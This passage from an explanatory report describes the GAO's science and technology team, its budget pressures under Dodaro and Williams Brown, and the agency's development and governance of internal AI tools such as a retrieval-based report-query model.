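Outside GAO, most of the debate has been about how to strengthen the team. Dan Lips, head of policy at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former Senate oversight aide, testified after Dodaro at the September 2023 hearing. He wanted Congress to establish the team in law as a separate entity. He said it needed independence and a more direct way of answering requests from Congress, which would fill some of the gap left by the Office of Technology Assessment. Persons also favored a law, partly to settle the boundary between the team's work and that of GAO's information technology auditors. A third witness, James-Christian Blockwood of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, thought GAO might need more investment to understand generative AI and audit how agencies use it.

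When asked earlier about updating GAO's legal powers in general, Dodaro told the subcommittee they were strong enough. He cautioned that because a president has to sign any new law, reopening GAO's statute would invite the executive branch into a discussion of how GAO audits it.

Each side has since gained an argument. A team created by GAO's own reorganization is easier for the next Comptroller General to shrink or break up than one established by law, and the job is now vacant. But the events of 2025 show how badly a bill about GAO's powers might have gone that year, and a law would not have protected the team from the House subcommittee, which was cutting the money. Dodaro's caution looks like the better judgment while the White House and GAO are in open dispute, though Lips would have the stronger case in a calmer period.

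Others doubt that GAO is the right place for this work. Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* took the 2025 proposal as a reason to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, noting that GAO does its scientific work on top of its duty to look for waste and fraud. A separate office would do only the scientific work, but it would depend on a single budget line, and that dependence made the old office easy to abolish.

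GAO has also faced criticism from a writer named Mittelsteadt, who thought it was slow and had too few dedicated experts. Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, replied in The Hill that GAO had hired more than 140 people for the team since 2019 and worked with 23 committees. His reply addresses the complaint about experts better than the one about speed. GAO has since started producing shorter assessments, including one on how companies develop generative AI, which suggests that it saw some truth in the complaint about speed.

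### After Dodaro

His successor, Williams Brown (2026), asked Congress in April for $860 million in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, an increase of 5.9 percent. Even with the increase, GAO would pay for only 3,210 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one). That is 10.2 percent fewer than in fiscal 2024, because the budget has been flat while pay and health insurance have become more expensive.

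Science and technology is still one of five priorities in her request. GAO plans assessments of hydrogen energy and water sensors, among other subjects, and in April it published a paper on neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. It may be giving Congress less quick advice, however. Across all subjects, GAO reported more than 1,100 instances of technical assistance to Congress in fiscal 2024 but only about 640 in fiscal 2025. Dodaro had already counted 560 by the middle of fiscal 2025, so it seems more likely that GAO changed how it counts than that the work nearly stopped in the second half.

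GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, released on October 16, 2026, commits the agency to assessing how the government uses and oversees AI, including whether AI policies and regulations work. Will (2026) reported in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that GAO also intends to streamline hiring in AI, data science and cybersecurity and to train existing staff in AI. Dodaro set much the same course, but he could add scientists while the agency's overall size held steady. Williams Brown has to add them while the agency shrinks, and departures have already hit its information technology unit hard. Unless Congress provides more money, each new AI specialist will probably replace someone who audits something else.

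## What he said about using AI inside GAO

When Kilmer asked in September 2023 how GAO used AI in its own work, Dodaro described one project. GAO had just brought in a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and write prose. The agency was considering loading all of its thousands of reports into the model so that staff could query them "in a much more sophisticated way". Once GAO was satisfied that the answers were accurate, it would open the tool to Congress and all its staff.

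According to the Committee on House Administration transcript, Dodaro said that Congress would query a database of GAO's own information that "would not be populated by other things", because that information was "reliable and accurate and verified". He did not say how accurate the answers would have to be or when this would happen.

Dodaro thought AI could also improve how GAO audits, but he gave no examples and added, "Mostly I am also preparing for what we audit." The wording is unclear, but in context he seems to put learning to audit other agencies' AI ahead of using AI at GAO. Ariga, the chief data scientist, who also ran the Innovation Lab, similarly said that week that GAO wanted to learn how generative AI works so that it could better oversee the agencies adopting it. By that standard, the project could be worthwhile even if Congress never used the tool.

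### How such a tool answers a question

"Loading" reports into a language model can mean training the model further on them, which changes the model. It can also mean giving the unchanged model relevant passages with each question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ariga was still considering training in September 2023, but by January 2024 GAO listed retrieval among the techniques for its chat tool.

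With retrieval, software cuts the reports into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into numbers the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. The model receives the question and those passages and writes an answer a piece at a time, choosing words that plausibly follow from the question, the passages and what it has already written.

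Keeping other sources out of the database controls which passages the model receives, but not what it learned from outside text before GAO got it, including English and many supposed facts. Dodaro's description of the reports may be fair, but it does not apply to the model's answers.

An AI tool could misreport GAO's work in several ways. If it held only the 2022 report on the Defense Department, it could list all seven of the report's recommendations as outstanding. That was correct when GAO published the report, but GAO now counts six as implemented. A model can also merge facts. Given Dodaro's figures of 77 percent for agencies and 80 percent for Congress, it might write that Congress acts on 77 percent of GAO's suggestions within four years. And if someone asks what GAO recommends on a subject GAO has never studied, the model may invent a recommendation that sounds like one of GAO's.

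A GAO specialist would probably catch these mistakes. A congressional aide is less likely to, because people who ask such questions usually don't know the answer. Links to the original passages help if the aide opens them.

Consistency is also a problem. In a podcast GAO recorded in his last weeks in office, Dodaro said that if a Republican and a Democrat each ask GAO a question, "you get the same answer". A language model may give different answers when two people word the same question differently, and can do so even when the wording is identical. Because GAO depends on the trust of both parties, inconsistent answers could do it more damage than an occasional wrong number.

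### Ariga's design

Ariga described the design in FedScoop's *GAO in 'experimentation phase' with AI model to query reports*. His staff had been working on it for eight to ten weeks and were comparing models that others had already trained. GAO would run the chosen model on its own infrastructure. Ariga considered this the only way to get the productivity gains securely, and it would let staff experiment with uses the lab had not thought of.

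Like Dodaro, he was concerned about outside sources and did not want answers drawn from places like Wikipedia. He also wanted to avoid an "auto magical" interface that did not explain its answers. The model would show users the steps it took to reach its answer, "rather than making stuff up". This suits auditors, who have to document how they reach their findings. But the model also writes these steps, so they can be as plausible and as wrong as the answer. They are most useful when they point to a passage that someone can check.

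One idea was to connect the tool to Congress.gov so that it could summarize what GAO had already reported on the subject of a hearing. Before wide use, the tool needed security approval and testing with a small, gradually expanding group of users. Ariga said the goal was to eventually invite everyone at GAO to try it.

### Persons's warning

Persons, who spoke after Dodaro at the same hearing, wanted faster change. He praised GAO's recent record on innovation but said that "evolutionary or half-step measures" would not prevent irrelevance and obsolescence. He pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in 60 days, and said GAO and its sister agencies needed a faster "clock speed", meaning the rate at which an organization changes.

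He also cited an article published in *Nature* that day on using language models to write first drafts of policy briefs. He compared these briefs to GAO's two-page explainers and said a model could deliver them in "minutes and hours versus days and weeks". This slightly overstates the time saved, since someone still has to check the draft's facts and decide what GAO is willing to publish.

Persons and Dodaro agreed on a good deal, and Persons did not attack Dodaro's plan. Persons imagined a dashboard that would give Congress answers drawn from GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office. When Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, worried that combining sources might narrow the range of views, Persons replied that the dashboard's builders could control its "data nutrition" and show where each piece of information came from.

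They differed over what GAO should do while it was still unsure. Dodaro's condition that accuracy come first protects a reputation that GAO would struggle to rebuild. But GAO's reports are public, so while GAO waits, an aide can already paste one into a commercial chatbot and get an answer that GAO has never tested. Dodaro's condition was reasonable, but without a target or a deadline it could postpone access indefinitely.

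### What became of the planned uses

On January 30, 2024, Ariga gave the Committee on House Administration a list of eight uses of AI that the Innovation Lab was working on. He said these could make staff more productive but would not replace them. GAO has since published an updated list, as of March 2026.

| Use in January 2024 | Purpose | Stage in January 2024 | Stage in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
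| Sorting large volumes of text, such as public comments | Group comments by theme | Late prototype | Operational |
| Summarizing draft mandates for GAO | Find work Congress is asking for, and spot duplication | Late prototype | Operational |
| Copyediting | Apply GAO's style guide, freeing staff to work on structure and clarity | Late prototype | Not listed |
| Answering questions about published reports | Summarize GAO's past work | Early prototype | Late prototype, as part of a broader staff tool |
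| Summarizing the staff survey | Find trends in written answers | Early prototype | Operational |
| Monitoring committee calendars and press releases | Match GAO's work to what members want | Early prototype | Early prototype |
| Extended reality glasses | Collect evidence on site and share it with colleagues elsewhere | Concept | Not listed |
| Help desk assistant | Sort technical requests and answer policy questions at any hour | Concept | Concept |

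In a speech reported by MeriTalk, Ariga said that glasses with built-in image recognition could identify medical devices while auditors visited a hospital.

The three uses that became operational help staff sort or summarize text. If one of them puts a public comment under the wrong theme, an auditor can move it. Answering questions is harder, which may be why the question-answering tool has taken longer, although GAO has not given a reason.

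The 2026 list has ten uses, five of them operational. One of the newer ones searches the findings of "single audits" and predicts where problems are likely. Single audits are the yearly audits required of states, local governments and nonprofits that spend large amounts of federal money. Another of the newer uses pulls information from documents such as PDFs and puts it into tables. Both are closer to auditing than anything Dodaro described in 2023.

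### Did the tool reach staff and Congress?

By August 2025, GAO's language model was called Galileo. Beth Killoran, GAO's chief information officer, told a conference that it would be "at the core" of what the agency does, according to MeriTalk's *GAO to Complete Cloud Transition by December, Expand Galileo LLM* (2025). GAO had been giving the model all of the agency's audit reports and comparing its answers with those of human staff. Killoran reported "pretty high success" and said GAO was preparing to expand its use.

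Her comparison is a sensible test of the condition Dodaro had set, but "pretty high" is hard to judge without a number. If congressional aides asked 1,000 questions a week and the tool got 95 percent right, GAO would be responsible for 50 wrong answers a week. How serious that was would depend greatly on whether the errors were misplaced dates or invented findings.

MeriTalk also reported that GAO released Galileo in 2023 and quoted Killoran as saying that the agency had to "build our own" because of its accounting and audit standards. However, Ariga's account suggests that GAO built its system around a model made elsewhere, and he was still describing an experiment in September 2023. GAO's March 2026 list does not use the name Galileo, but it includes a "Generative AI Tool for GAO Staff", almost certainly the same project, and classes it as a late-stage prototype.

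Some staff have evidently used the tool, but there is no public evidence that it has reached everyone at GAO or that Congress has received access. None of the ten listed uses lets members or their aides query GAO's reports directly. The closest is the early prototype for congressional outreach, which would help GAO send members material that matches their interests.

In the podcast, two years after describing the plan, Dodaro brought up AI only as a subject of GAO's technology assessments. He did not mention the tool when he listed what he was proudest of.

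### Williams Brown's case for AI in auditing

Acting Comptroller General Williams Brown sees AI largely as a way to cope with having fewer people. She told Senate appropriators in April 2026 that GAO would increase its use of AI "for our audit work and operations". She said this would require money for technology and training but would speed up the work and free staff for "higher-order" tasks. She called funding such efficiencies "an imperative" because a smaller workforce would have to meet the same demand. GAO's chief data officer, Lindsey Saul, has also said that AI tools are helping the agency keep up with growing requests for audits, according to Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool*.

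Williams Brown said that some of GAO's tools "could have applicability for other legislative branch agencies", and that a working group of those agencies was sharing its experience. She did not repeat Dodaro's promise to Congress. This sharing might eventually lead to something like Persons's dashboard, but lending software to the Congressional Research Service is different from letting every aide query GAO's reports.

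Her efficiency argument is plausible, particularly for reading thousands of public comments. But GAO cannot yet show how much its use of AI saves. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), published that August, the agency acknowledged that it still had to develop ways to track the costs and benefits of its AI and link them to its budget. Dodaro had wanted to ask other agencies whether their AI investments were paying off, a question GAO would have trouble answering about its own.

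### GAO's rules for itself

In the strategy, GAO promises to hold itself to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. A council led by the chief technology officer and the chief scientist reviews proposed uses of AI and sends recommendations to a higher board for approval. GAO plans to pilot every broad use before committing to it long term. It lists inaccurate results, data breaches and unauthorized use by staff as risks.

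GAO also rated its own progress under five headings. It rated governance, choice of uses, workforce and monitoring as "developing", the middle of three levels, and data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest. It had yet to inventory its internal data, and much of its information is in audit documents instead of organized databases. Dodaro had complained about the quality of data in other agencies, and GAO's own data also needs work. The low rating suggests that preparing the material for an AI tool is harder than "loading" makes it sound, but it doesn't mean that GAO's published findings are unreliable.

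The most important rule is that when AI-generated content informs an audit, staff must review it before use, ground it in sources that others can verify, and disclose it. GAO's public web page on AI lists the first two requirements but omits disclosure, the one Congress would most need to know about. A small lapse in Williams Brown's April testimony shows why disclosure alone is not enough. In the online version, the text description of a figure on GAO's own use of AI consists of the word "Diagram" and the notice "AI-generated content may be incorrect."

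Dodaro's plan relied on verified sources and on testing the tool before its release. The 2026 rule also requires a person to check each piece of output, which better protects against wrong answers drawn from accurate reports. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his promise to Congress, because an aide who queried the tool directly would get an answer that nobody at GAO had reviewed. The rule covers GAO's audits and does not forbid direct access. But to provide it, GAO would have to either accept a lower standard for answers to Congress than for its own drafts or have staff check the answers first, which would eliminate much of the speed that made the idea attractive.
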